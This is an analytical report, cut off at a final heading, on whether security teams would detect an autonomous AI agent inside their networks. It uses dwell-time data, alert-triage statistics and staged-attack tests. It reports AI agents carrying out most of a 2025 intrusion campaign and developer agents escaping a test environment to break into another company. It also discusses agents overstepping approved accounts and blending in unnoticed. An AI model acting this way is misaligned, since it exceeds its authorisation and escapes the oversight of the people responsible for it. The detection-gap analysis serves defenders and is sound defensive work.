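# Would defenders notice an autonomous AI agent inside their network?

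## What does it take for defenders to notice an intruder?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Its harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. During 2025 and 2026, such agents began to appear in attacks on companies and governments. Agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a network, is an agent intrusion if an autonomous agent chooses most of the steps, regardless of who launched the agent.

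Network defenders built their tools and routines to catch human intruders and ordinary malicious software. Whether they would notice an AI agent depends first on how they notice any intruder, which involves more steps, and more chances to miss one, than the word "detected" suggests.

### From a log entry to a recognised intrusion

Defenders monitor a network through telemetry, the records that computers, networks and cloud services keep of what happens on them, such as a login, a program starting or a file moving from one machine to another. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call any such observable occurrence an event in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. Nearly all events are innocent. The guide reserves the word "incident" for an occurrence that endangers information or systems without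 lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security policy.

Defenders' telemetry does not cover every machine on their network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and permissions, so its security team cannot see what happens on the other two. Coverage is worse for less conventional equipment. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 security staff, and only 45 per cent reported that their team monitored, even in part, equipment such as industrial controllers, smart sensors and building systems.

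If an intruder's activity is recorded, software still has to pick it out. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on individual computers and can block programs. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects telemetry from many sources and searches it for signs of attack, using rules and a baseline of normal activity. It can connect an odd login on one machine with an odd file transfer on another. Both tools raise alerts, which are messages that some recorded activity may be hostile. Rules that are too lax let real attacks pass without an alert, while rules that are too strict produce so many false alarms that staff stop reacting properly, which is called alert fatigue. The Australian Signals Directorate considers overly strict rules the more common problem.

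Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches them and starts the response. The team first does triage, deciding which alerts deserve investigation and how urgently. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its nine-person SOC received 115 million alerts in that time, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01 per cent belonged to attacks that succeeded, and at least 27 per cent came from attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were known as benign triggers, meaning that the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation keeps because an older system needs it.

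The research centre has an unusually open network, so its figures may not be typical of a business such as a bank, and from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of those alerts before any person had to. Companies report fewer alerts, but still more than their staff can read. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to handle them, and time to investigate 37 per cent. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the uninvestigated share at nearly half in many organisations. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) puts the average uninvestigated share at 28 per cent, from a survey in which 60 per cent of respondents also said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. Vendors paid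 for all three pieces of research and have an interest in gloomy results, and the figures vary widely, but the arithmetic behind them is hard to dispute. The SANS Institute, a training body that published Fuchs's paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, or nearly 94 analysts working without a break.

An analyst then investigates the alert by pulling up the records around it and looking for an innocent explanation. Analysts can still miss a real attack at this stage. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate alerts, reports that experienced human analysts usually recognise 85 to 90 per cent of true attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. It attributes these ranges to "SOC operational data", so they are better read as a rule of thumb than as a measurement.

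Some intrusions are discovered without any of these systems. Crowley asked what triggers a response from the SOC, and respondents could choose several answers. Endpoint alerts led with 86 per cent, but reports from users, at 77 per cent, were almost as common as automated SIEM alerts, at 78. Sixty-three per cent named threat hunting, in which analysts search the telemetry for intruders that no alert has flagged. These figures measure how many respondents use each route, not how many intrusions it uncovers. Nelson and colleagues also advise organisations to take seriously complaints from outsiders that one of the organisation's machines is attacking someone else's.

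### Five outcomes that people run together

A US federal agency began responding to an intrusion 16 days after its security software first raised an alert, according to an account published in September 2025 by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The intruders entered a public-facing server on 11 July 2024. Four days later the agency's EDR software flagged one of their tools on that server, but nobody looked at the alert. The intruders went on to a web server, which had no endpoint protection, and from there to a database server. This was lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine or account to others. On 24 July the intruders separately broke into a second public-facing server. The SOC did not respond until 31 July, when the EDR software flagged a suspicious file on the database server and more alerts followed. It then isolated the database server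 and began the investigation that uncovered the rest of the intrusion.

In ordinary usage, that intrusion could be said to have been "detected" on either 15 July or 31 July, and a vendor and a victim might well choose different dates. Distinguishing five outcomes gives a clearer account.

| Outcome | What it requires | The US agency in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Telemetry of the activity exists | Yes, in part: CISA later rebuilt events from logs and from traces on disk |
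| Alerted | A security tool raises an alert about it | 15 July |
| Noticed | A responsible person recognises that an intrusion is under way or has happened | 31 July |
| Noticed in time | The recognition comes early enough to limit the harm | Partly: the SOC contained the intrusion after it had reached four servers |
| Recognised as an agent's work | Someone establishes that an autonomous agent chose most of the steps | Not in question in this case |

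Defenders notice an intruder when a person learns of the intrusion, so a log entry or an unread alert does not count. The time from the intruder's first access to that discovery is the dwell time; in this case, it was twenty days. A tool can also defeat an attack that nobody notices, as when the automatic system at the Illinois centre blocked suspicious addresses without any person taking part. This is a good result for the defenders, but they learn little about who was trying to get in.

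The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a standard for analysing security measures, ties what counts as noticing "in time" to the velocity of a loss event, meaning how long the event takes to go from its beginning to its maximum damage. Checks every few days, for example, are useless against an intrusion that needs only hours to do its worst. Nelson and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in the attack, when the damage may also be much larger. The federal agency's intruders, for example, became easier to see partly because they kept going.

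The last outcome is somewhat separate from the other four, because a SOC can notice an intruder and expel it without ever learning that it was an agent. The investigation that might show whether it was an agent is slow even for ordinary attacks, taking 53 days on average at the Illinois centre. The company that runs the model may also recognise an agent at work before the victim has noticed anything.

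### The odds for a single action

The FAIR Institute breaks detection into visibility (evidence exists), monitoring (someone or something reviews it) and recognition (the reviewer can tell it from normal activity). It joins them with a logical AND, so that a serious enough failure in any one of them defeats the whole. The standard stops at the logic. To get a number, one can treat each step as a probability that depends on the step before and multiply them:

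P(noticed) = P(recorded) × P(alerted, if recorded) × P(investigated, if alerted) × P(recognised, if investigated)

Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that the four values are 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Then

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.144

or about 0.14. Out of 1,000 such actions, 900 leave a record, 360 raise an alert, 180 get an investigation and 144 lead someone to recognise an intrusion. None of the four values looks disastrous by itself, yet six actions in seven pass without anyone realising what they were. The product also shows where effort pays. Perfect recording would lift the result only to 0.16, while doubling the share of recorded actions that raise an alert would double it to about 0.29.

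These numbers are invented, but the 0.5 for investigation falls within the range of the vendors' surveys, 37 to 72 per cent. Those surveys count all alerts, whereas triage is meant to move the dangerous ones up the queue. An alert about a real attack may therefore be more likely than average to be investigated, or less likely if the tool gave it a low priority. The 0.8 for recognition is a little below the *SIR-Bench* range. The 0.4 for alerting is the value most likely to vary with what the intruder does and where. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in their four years of data, although alerts from individual computers, which they did not have, might have caught some of these. Organisations can test their own odds by staging an authorised attack, in which a red team plays the intruder and the defenders being tested are the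 blue team.

The 0.14 applies to a single action. An intrusion involves many actions, so the chance that defenders notice at least one is higher, though misses tend to cluster because a server without logs hides everything that happens on it. The formula also covers only detection through alerts. A user who reports a strange message, or an analyst who is hunting for intruders, can find one even if all of its actions scored zero at the second step.

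### Whose agent is it?

What defenders can see depends a good deal on how the agent came to be in the network. Most people picture an outside attacker running the agent against a target. The target's defenders then have the kinds of evidence a human intruder would leave, such as logins, programs and traffic, but they can't see the attacker's instructions, the model's reasoning or the harness. The model's provider may see the requests that reach its service, as Anthropic did in the 2025 campaign. Mittelsteadt and colleagues doubt that this advantage will last. An attacker can split the work among several providers so that none sees enough to understand it. If the attacker uses only open models, which anyone can download and run privately, no provider can monitor the requests.

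A developer's own agent can also leave its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders at the organisation that the agent enters see an unknown outsider and have no particular reason to suspect a test gone wrong. The developer's staff are much better placed, because they know from the start that the actor is an agent and can keep its output, a list of every tool it used and a record of traffic leaving the test environment. But someone still has to read these records, and the same chain of alert, triage and investigation applies to them as to any other telemetry.

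The remaining possibility involves no break-in. A company gives an agent an account to maintain servers, for example, and the agent uses it to open files or change settings that its task does not cover. Under the definition that Nelson and colleagues use, this is an incident if it violates a security policy. The company owns the account, the logs and often the agent's own record of its steps, so it may have plenty of evidence. The incident is hard to recognise, however, because an approved account is using approved tools. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think current methods are poorly equipped to answer basic questions, including whether an agent is operating within its authorised boundaries and whether a given activity is an agent's or a person's. They also expect hostile agents to blend in with the growing number of agents that organisations deploy themselves.

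An agent that oversteps in this way would show up mainly in the records of accounts and permissions, which security staff call identity. In a comment printed with Crowley's survey, SANS instructor Maxim Deweerdt writes that most teams have deliberately built coverage of individual computers but only assume they have coverage of identity.

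## How long do intruders stay hidden, and how many are never found?

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders had been in a network for a median of 14 days before they were detected, up from 11 the year before. This period is called dwell time. The figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates attacks for the affected organisations.

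These intruders were people, as far as the investigators could tell. Some used AI models to write persuasive messages or malicious software, but Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Dwell times therefore show how defenders fare against the opponents they prepared for, and are a natural starting point for guessing how an agent would do. Their large weakness is that they cover only intruders who were eventually found.

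### From 416 days to 14

The median time intruders stay hidden has fallen to two weeks, from well over a year in 2011, the first year in Mandiant's series. In that year, victims discovered only 6 per cent of the intrusions themselves.

| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Median where the victim made the discovery (days) | Median where someone else told the victim (days) | Share of cases the victim discovered |
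|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
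| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Security teams have become quicker at finding intruders. When victims found the intruder without help, the median time to discovery fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to 9 days in 2025. But the share of known intrusions that victims discover themselves has not grown. It peaked at 62 per cent in 2017, dropped to 37 per cent in 2022 and recovered to 52 per cent in 2025.

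The jump from 11 days to 25 in the fourth column is probably not a real slowdown. For 2024, Google Cloud (2025) gave a median of 26 days when an outside organisation raised the alarm and 5 days when the attacker did, and the 11 appears to combine both groups. For 2025, Mandiant's text gives 25 days for notice from outside, and its chart gives 26 for outside organisations alone. On that reading, outside organisations took about as long to raise the alarm in both years.

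Dwell times also vary widely around the median. In 2025, 41.5 per cent lasted a week or less, 20.1 per cent lasted between 8 and 30 days, and nearly four in ten lasted more than a month. About 12 per cent lasted more than six months and 6 per cent more than a year. Long dwell times have become rarer since 2018, when 19 per cent lasted more than a year and only 15 per cent ended within a week.

Much of the variation comes from what the intruder is after. Spies want to stay, and espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get technical jobs at companies abroad and earn money for the regime. Several of them went undetected for more than a year. They are the closest human parallel to an agent that oversteps its task from an approved account, because their employers gave them access and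 work.

Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to these two kinds of case. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2024, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55 per cent to 41. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, says the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. That may be so, but the change in the mix of cases could explain the rise by itself. If a firm investigates more four-month cases, its median goes up even when no type of intruder has become harder to find.

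### What a ransom note does to the figures

The victim's own staff or tools found the first evidence of the intrusion in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases. An outside organisation, such as the police or a security company, alerted the victim in 34 per cent. The attacker did so in the remaining 14 per cent, usually with a ransom note.

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, accounted for 13 per cent of the investigations. Victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44 per cent of those cases, discovered it themselves in 41 per cent, and heard from an outsider in 15 per cent. Attackers announced themselves after a median of 5 days, while victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of 12. These are different cases, so the gap does not prove that the victims notified by attackers would have needed another week. It does mean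 that many of the shortest dwell times in the record reflect when the attacker chose to demand payment and have little to do with how well anyone was watching.

An agent that demands no ransom sends no such notice, so a baseline for it can exclude the cases that attackers revealed. That leaves 86 of every 100 cases. Victims discovered 52 of these (about 60 per cent) and outsiders revealed 34 (about 40 per cent). Mandiant's separate figures for cases without ransomware are almost the same. Victims discovered 53 per cent of those cases, outsiders revealed 37 per cent and attackers revealed 10 per cent (a thief can also extort money by threatening to publish stolen data). Without the cases that attackers revealed, the victims' share is 59 per cent.

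Mandiant's published share of intrusions found by victims can rise when more intruders escape notice. Out of 100 cases, victims found 52 themselves, and the attackers revealed another 14. If those 14 attackers had kept quiet, security teams might eventually have found them all, bringing their total to 66 out of 100. But if nobody had ever found them, Mandiant would have recorded only 86 cases, and the victims' share would have risen to 60 per cent, although they had found the same 52 intrusions.

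Excluding the cases that attackers revealed can't shorten the median dwell time either. Of every 100 cases, about 50 had a dwell time of 14 days or less. Attackers revealed 14 of the 100, and the median for those was 7 days, so at least 7 of them are among the 50. Removing all 14 leaves 86 cases, of which at most 43 lasted 14 days or less, so the median for the rest is 14 days or longer.

### Why other series give three days or six months

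Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median dwell time of 3 days across 661 attacks that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84 per cent of the cases, and those with 250 or fewer accounted for more than half.

The 3-day figure also combines two different groups. In 69 per cent of the cases, Sophos was already monitoring the client's network, and the median was 2 days. The other 31 per cent came from its incident response teams, which investigate attacks for organisations that call for help. Their median was 5 days, or 6 where no ransomware was involved. Monitoring probably explains some of the difference, although organisations that pay for it may also be better protected in other ways. A firm with more emergency callouts and fewer monitoring clients would report a higher overall figure, even if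 intruders in each group were found just as quickly.

Even when defenders detect an attack within days, they are often too late to stop data theft. In the Sophos cases, stolen data typically left the network a little over three days after the attack began, and less than two hours before anyone detected the attack.

Firms that do similar work report different median dwell times for the same year. *Detection at dusk* (Black Hat Middle East and Africa, 2025) lists three medians for 2024: about 11 days from Mandiant, 7 from Unit 42 (the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks), and 2 from Sophos. The firms have different clients, and those clients attract different intruders.

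The 2026 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report gives a much longer average of 247 days, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Only the 183 days taken to identify a breach are comparable with dwell time, since the other 64 are spent containing it. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the total had fallen for five years before rising in this edition.

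Even 183 days is thirteen times Mandiant's median of 14. One reason is that IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, whereas the length of the longest cases doesn't affect a median. Mandiant's own mean would be well above its median. If every one of its 2025 cases had the shortest dwell time in its band (zero days for the band of a week or less, 8 days for the next, 31 for the one after that, and so on), the mean would still be about 45 days, three times the median. If each case instead fell in the middle of its band, and the handful in the open-ended top band lasted five years, the mean would be about 116 days.

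The rest of the gap probably comes from which organisations IBM counts. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that each breach compromised between 2,590 and 115,380 records. An organisation that expels an intruder before any records are compromised is not in that sample, so IBM's figures leave out many of the quickest discoveries. Ponemon also relies on interviews with the organisations, while Mandiant's investigators work from the traces in the network.

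In IBM's data, organisations that took more than 200 days to identify and contain a breach lost an average of $5.65 million, against $4.32 million for faster ones. SecureWorld attributes almost all of this difference to speed, but the figures don't establish that, because a large and complicated breach would probably both cost more and take longer to resolve.

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers many more cases than the others. SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) counts 31,000 incidents in the latest edition, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, across 145 countries. The report is useful largely for showing how intruders get in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that software flaws were the entry point in 31 per cent of breaches, exceeding stolen credentials for the first time. The report's definitions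 also matter for counting hidden intruders. In the previous edition, an incident counted as a breach only if data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party (ASIS International, 2025), so an intruder who entered a network, looked around and waited would count as an incident at most.

The series differ just as much on attackers' use of AI. IBM classes one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, while Sophos found only one verified case of an attacker using generative AI in its whole year of casework, a faked video that the target promptly reported. The two figures measure different things. Nearly half of the attacks IBM counted as AI-enabled involved deepfake impersonation, and others used malware that an AI had written. A person can use either and then carry out the intrusion by hand, so IBM's figure doesn't show how many intrusions agents carried out.

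Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage is a better guide than any of the headline figures for an agent trying to stay hidden in a large organisation. The ransomware cases are a closer match for an agent that sets off destructive software within hours.

### Intrusions that lasted for years

The longest cases in Mandiant's 2025 record involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder keep controlling a machine. The average dwell time in these cases was 393 days. This is a mean, so it is more comparable to IBM's figure than to the 14 days. The group responsible, which Mandiant calls UNC6201 and suspects of links to China, concentrated on network appliances and the systems that run an organisation's virtual machines. Much of this equipment can't run EDR software. The group also collected valid passwords, so its activity looked like the work of system administrators.

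Mandiant describes three other campaigns of this kind. One group, which broadly matches what public reports call Salt Typhoon, has probably been active since 2020 and targets the routers and core networks of telecommunications companies. A suspected Iranian group reached aerospace and defence companies through their less well-defended suppliers. An unnamed third group, which Mandiant suspects of working for a state, removed traces of its activity from networks that already had limited EDR and logging. In all four campaigns, some intrusions lasted several years.

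All four groups posed as legitimate users. Their patience and discipline helped them stay hidden, but so did the condition of the networks they entered. An AI agent on a router that nobody monitors would be as hard to notice as a human spy, for as long as it stayed there.

Intrusions this long outlast the logs that record them. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, according to Mandiant, and even 360 days of logs would not cover the average BRICKSTORM case. EDR systems often store alerts for 180 days or more, but they typically keep the detailed record of activity on each computer for only 7 to 30 days. Sophos found that missing logs were the second most common weakness in its cases, after the lack of multi-factor authentication. The number of cases in which logs had expired too soon doubled in a year, mainly because some firewalls keep logs for seven days by default,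 and a few for only 24 hours.

Mandiant mainly worries that investigators can't tell how the intruder got in, and so can't be confident that they have blocked the intruder's return. Short-lived logs may also make the published dwell times too low, because Mandiant measures from the first evidence of malicious activity. If an intruder has been present for 393 days and the only evidence is in logs that go back 90 days, the measured dwell time can't exceed 90 days. The error will usually be smaller than this, because investigators often have other traces, such as the dates of files on a disk.

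Some intrusions become impossible to find. When a security company publishes the signs of a newly discovered campaign, other organisations can search their old logs for them. An organisation with 90 days of logs will find nothing if the intruder left four months ago, and may reasonably conclude that it was never a victim.

### The intrusions that nobody finds

An intrusion that nobody ever discovers has no dwell time, so it does nothing to raise the median.

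Imagine 100 intrusions of which defenders, outsiders or the attackers themselves ever reveal 60. Among those 60 the median dwell time is 14 days. Half of the 60, which is 30, came to light within 14 days, so the chance that an intrusion comes to light in its first two weeks is 30 per cent. A reader who sees the published median of 14 days would probably guess 50 per cent. In general,

P(found within t days) = s × F(t)

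where s is the share of intrusions that anyone ever finds and F(t) is the share of the found ones that come to light within t days. Mandiant's distribution supplies F. It is 41.5 per cent for a week and 61.6 per cent for 30 days. With s at 0.6, those become about 25 per cent and 37 per cent of all intrusions. The breach series contain no value for s.

A change in s can also move the median in the wrong direction. Suppose that defenders in the same example search old systems and find 10 of the 40 hidden intrusions, each more than a year old. They have now found 70 intrusions, but only 30 of them (43 per cent) within two weeks, so the median rises above 14 days even though the defenders did better. Now suppose instead that the intruders had hidden a little more carefully, and the 10 slowest discoveries among the original 60 had never happened. Then 30 of the 50 known intrusions were found within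 two weeks, and the median falls below 14 days.

This makes the 2025 rise in Mandiant's median hard to interpret. The extra espionage cases may mean that spies hid for longer, that there were more of them, or that investigators got better at finding spies who would have been missing from the statistics in earlier years.

The figures on who raised the alarm offer a rough way to think about s. Outsiders revealed 34 of the 86 intrusions in which the attacker sent no notice. For simplicity, we assume the victims would never have found those 34 themselves. Outsiders can't have caught everything the victims missed, only some share q. The victims then missed 34/q intrusions in all, of which 34/q − 34 remain undiscovered.

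| Share of the victims' misses that outsiders catch (q) | Intrusions nobody finds | All intrusions without an attacker's notice | Share that anyone finds | Share that victims find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.5 | 94.5 | 91% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 120 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 102 | 188 | 46% | 28% |

The values of q are invented, and every row fits Mandiant's published shares equally well. Victims could make 52 discoveries and outsiders 34 whether almost every intrusion is eventually found or more than half never are. The simplifying assumption makes the table slightly overstate the share never found, because victims would eventually have found some of the 34 themselves.

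Biologists have a standard method for estimating how many fish live in a lake, and it can also estimate a number like q. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Here, one would take the 52 intrusions that the victims discovered and count those that outsiders had also spotted independently. If the count were 26, q would be about 0.5. Mandiant's published shares can't be used to get this count, because they assign each intrusion a single source of discovery.

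Even if the overlap were known, the estimate of hidden intrusions would probably be too low. The method assumes that outsiders are as likely to notice an intrusion the victim missed as one the victim found. But an intruder who uses valid passwords on a router without security software is hard for anyone to detect, while both the victim and the police are likely to notice a clumsy one. The overlap among the easy cases would therefore overstate how well outsiders detect the difficult ones.

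For an agent, s could be lower or higher than for a human intruder. An agent that steals no data and asks for no money gives outsiders less to find, since no stolen files turn up for sale. But the AI company that runs the agent's model may spot it and warn the victim. Records of past breaches can't show which effect is larger. A staged attack avoids this problem because the people who run it know how many intrusions there were to find.

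## How often do defenders catch attacks staged to test them?

Only about one in seven simulated attacks raised an alert in the largest recent set of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026). Defenders have done little better in the published exercises with human attackers. In 2022 a red team from CISA spent three months moving around the network of a large infrastructure organisation, and the defenders did not catch it.

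Unlike investigators of real breaches, testers know every step of the attack and when it happened. They can check afterwards what each step left in the defenders' logs and whether anyone reacted. Staged attacks are somewhat less realistic, though, because the testers choose which attacks to stage and how hard they are to spot.

Tests of security tools measure detection only up to the alert. Finding out whether a person then recognises the intrusion requires staging an attack against a working security team.

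### One simulated attack in seven raises an alert

Picus Security sells software that organisations use to simulate known attacks on their own networks and see how their defences respond. The company pools the results in a yearly *Blue Report*. The 2026 edition draws on more than 338 million simulations run on live networks in the first half of the year (Mitchell, 2026, *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*). Defences blocked 69 per cent of the simulated attacks, logged 58 per cent and raised an alert for 14 per cent.

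The earlier figures come from Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* (2024) and from Picus Security (2025). The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that defences logged every attack that raised an alert.

| Edition | Blocked | Logged | Raised an alert | Alerts per 100 logged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 37% | 16% | 43 |
| 2024 | 69% | 54% | 12% | 22 |
| 2025 | 62% | 54% | 14% | 26 |
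| 2026 | 69% | 58% | 14% | 24 |

Since 2023, the share of staged attacks that left a log entry on the systems of Picus's customers has risen by 21 percentage points, while the share that raised an alert has fallen by two points. The customers' tools therefore flag a smaller proportion of the evidence they collect.

An alert matters most when the defences have failed to block the attack. In 2026, 31 of every 100 simulated attacks got through and 14 of every 100 raised an alert, but these figures don't separate alerts for blocked attacks from alerts for successful ones. At most, 45 per cent of the successful attacks raised an alert, which would be the case if every alert was for an attack that got through. If the alerts were spread evenly over blocked and successful attacks, the share would be 14 per cent.

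Defences also do much worse once an attacker has a working login. They blocked 37 per cent of the simulated actions that followed authenticated access. Those actions resemble what the patient spies in Mandiant's records did, and what an agent would do if it overstepped its task from an approved account. In the 2025 edition, which covered 160 million simulations, defences blocked 3 per cent of attempts to steal data, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* (2025).

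Picus sells tools for finding and fixing security weaknesses, so it profits from bad results. Its enormous sample is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts simulations rather than organisations, and a customer that repeats the same test every night adds to the total each time. Some of the alerts are probably missing by choice. A security team that already has more alerts than it can read may not want one for an attack its tools have blocked, or for a command its own administrators use all day.

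Even so, faults cause many of the missing alerts. In the 2025 edition, incomplete log data caused half of the detection rule failures, according to TechRound (2025). Other rules failed because of performance problems, configuration errors or log sources that had stopped working. An attack can therefore be logged too incompletely to trigger the rule written for it.

Picus's figures can replace two of the invented values in the calculation of the odds for a single action. With 0.58 for recording and 0.24 for alerting, and the same illustrative 0.5 for investigation and 0.8 for recognition, the result is

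0.58 × 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.056

or about 6 actions in 100, where the invented values gave 14.

### Why vendors can report 100 per cent

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, runs independent tests of security products called the ATT&CK Evaluations, named after ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE's staff re-enact the methods of known groups against each product and classify what the product detected at each small step. In the 2025 round, they imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group, and included attacks on cloud systems for the first time (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, 2025).

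Several of the eleven participating companies advertised perfect scores. CrowdStrike reported 100 per cent detection and protection with no false alarms, according to TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025). Sophos says its product raised a useful alert for every step of both scenarios.

The two tests measure different things, which helps explain the gap between those claims and the 14 per cent figure. In MITRE's test, vendors configure their own products and know that an attack is coming. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, point out that the public results don't disclose which settings vendors changed to improve their scores. After the 2024 round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned buyers to distrust any claim of 100 per cent. Mellen suggested that vendors making such claims were showing only the flattering parts of their results,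 or had turned on settings that would be unworkable in a real organisation.

Customers have good reasons to choose less strict settings. Microsoft's EDR product has more than 100 baseline settings, and the company advises customers to run each new rule for 30 days without blocking anything, to see which legitimate programs it would stop. MITRE's results are best read as showing what a product can do when its maker runs it, while Picus's show what a mixture of products does after customers have installed them and used them for a while. Much of the difference may therefore come from configuration and maintenance, although the two tests also use different attacks.

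MITRE does try to penalise products that flag everything. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* praises the round that added cloud attacks for its more realistic environment and its tests for false alarms. But it also says many security staff struggle to interpret the results, because MITRE publishes a lot of data without saying which outcomes are better.

The number of vendors taking part fell from nearly 30 in past rounds to 11 in 2025, according to *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* (Chelmo, 2026). Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they needed the staff and money elsewhere. The most recent results therefore leave out some of the most widely used products.

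In 2024, independent researchers Shen and colleagues reanalysed about 16,400 of MITRE's detection results, covering 37 vendors, and reached a less favourable conclusion than the vendors had. As Prinos and Brush summarise the work, products tended to split a single attack into separate alerts, and an alert about one step was not certain enough for a product to act on. Shen and colleagues concluded that products need to connect the steps of an attack. A product could score well on every step without showing the analyst that the steps belonged to the same attack.

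Prinos and Brush also describe two studies that did not use MITRE's results. Virkud and colleagues (2024) found that the detection rules of three products covered 48 to 55 per cent of the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, and that having a rule for a technique did not guarantee that a product would catch an attack that used it. Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) ran four attack scenarios against eleven commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. That result is now five years old, and the makers of these products update them continuously.

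### Twenty automated attacks on one product

Prinos and Brush ran their own test in May 2026 on Microsoft Defender XDR, which they describe as the market leader. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool called NodeZero, and they used NodeZero as the attacker. Over nine days they ran 20 attacks on a laboratory network of eight machines. They mainly wanted to test AI models that adjust a defender's settings, but they also recorded what the product did while an attack was known to be under way.

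They checked two rules closely. One guards against the theft of passwords from a computer's memory. NodeZero tried to steal stored passwords 370 times, and the rule fired 55 times. Most of those firings were responses to ordinary Windows activity, so the true detection rate was probably lower than 15 per cent. The other rule guards against a method of running commands remotely. It fired 47 times against 66 attempts, or 71 per cent, mostly on programs that NodeZero had started.

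Neither rule produced a log entry within a minute of the action it should have caught. The median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. Microsoft's logs record such events only once an hour for each process, so a rule could have stopped several actions but left only one entry. An analyst working from those logs could easily underestimate what the product had done, or match the entry to the wrong action.

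The paper also gives "detection" percentages between 86 and 100 for entire attacks. Their denominator is a combined table of attack and defence events, so they do not measure the share of the attacker's actions that the product detected. For some single attacks that table has more than 3,000 entries, while NodeZero took about 2,400 actions in all 20 attacks together.

The most encouraging result was accidental. Defender XDR has an automated component that can cut off a user account or isolate a machine without human approval. In early trials, alerts left over from previous attacks caused this component to treat the machines as high-risk, and it blocked NodeZero so thoroughly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the old alerts before each attack so that they had something to measure. In a real network, nobody would clear alerts to help an intruder,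 so one who had already raised many might be blocked.

However, the component was erratic. Its blocking actions rose from 111 in one attack to 991 in another two days later, although nobody had changed its settings. In the attacks that followed the initial measurements, it contained essentially one user account, the one NodeZero had entered through, and left alone the other accounts NodeZero used, including administrators' accounts. The study covered one product, one attack tool and a very small network, so it can't provide a general detection rate. It also had no security team, so it didn't test whether people would notice the attacks.

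### Three exercises against working security teams

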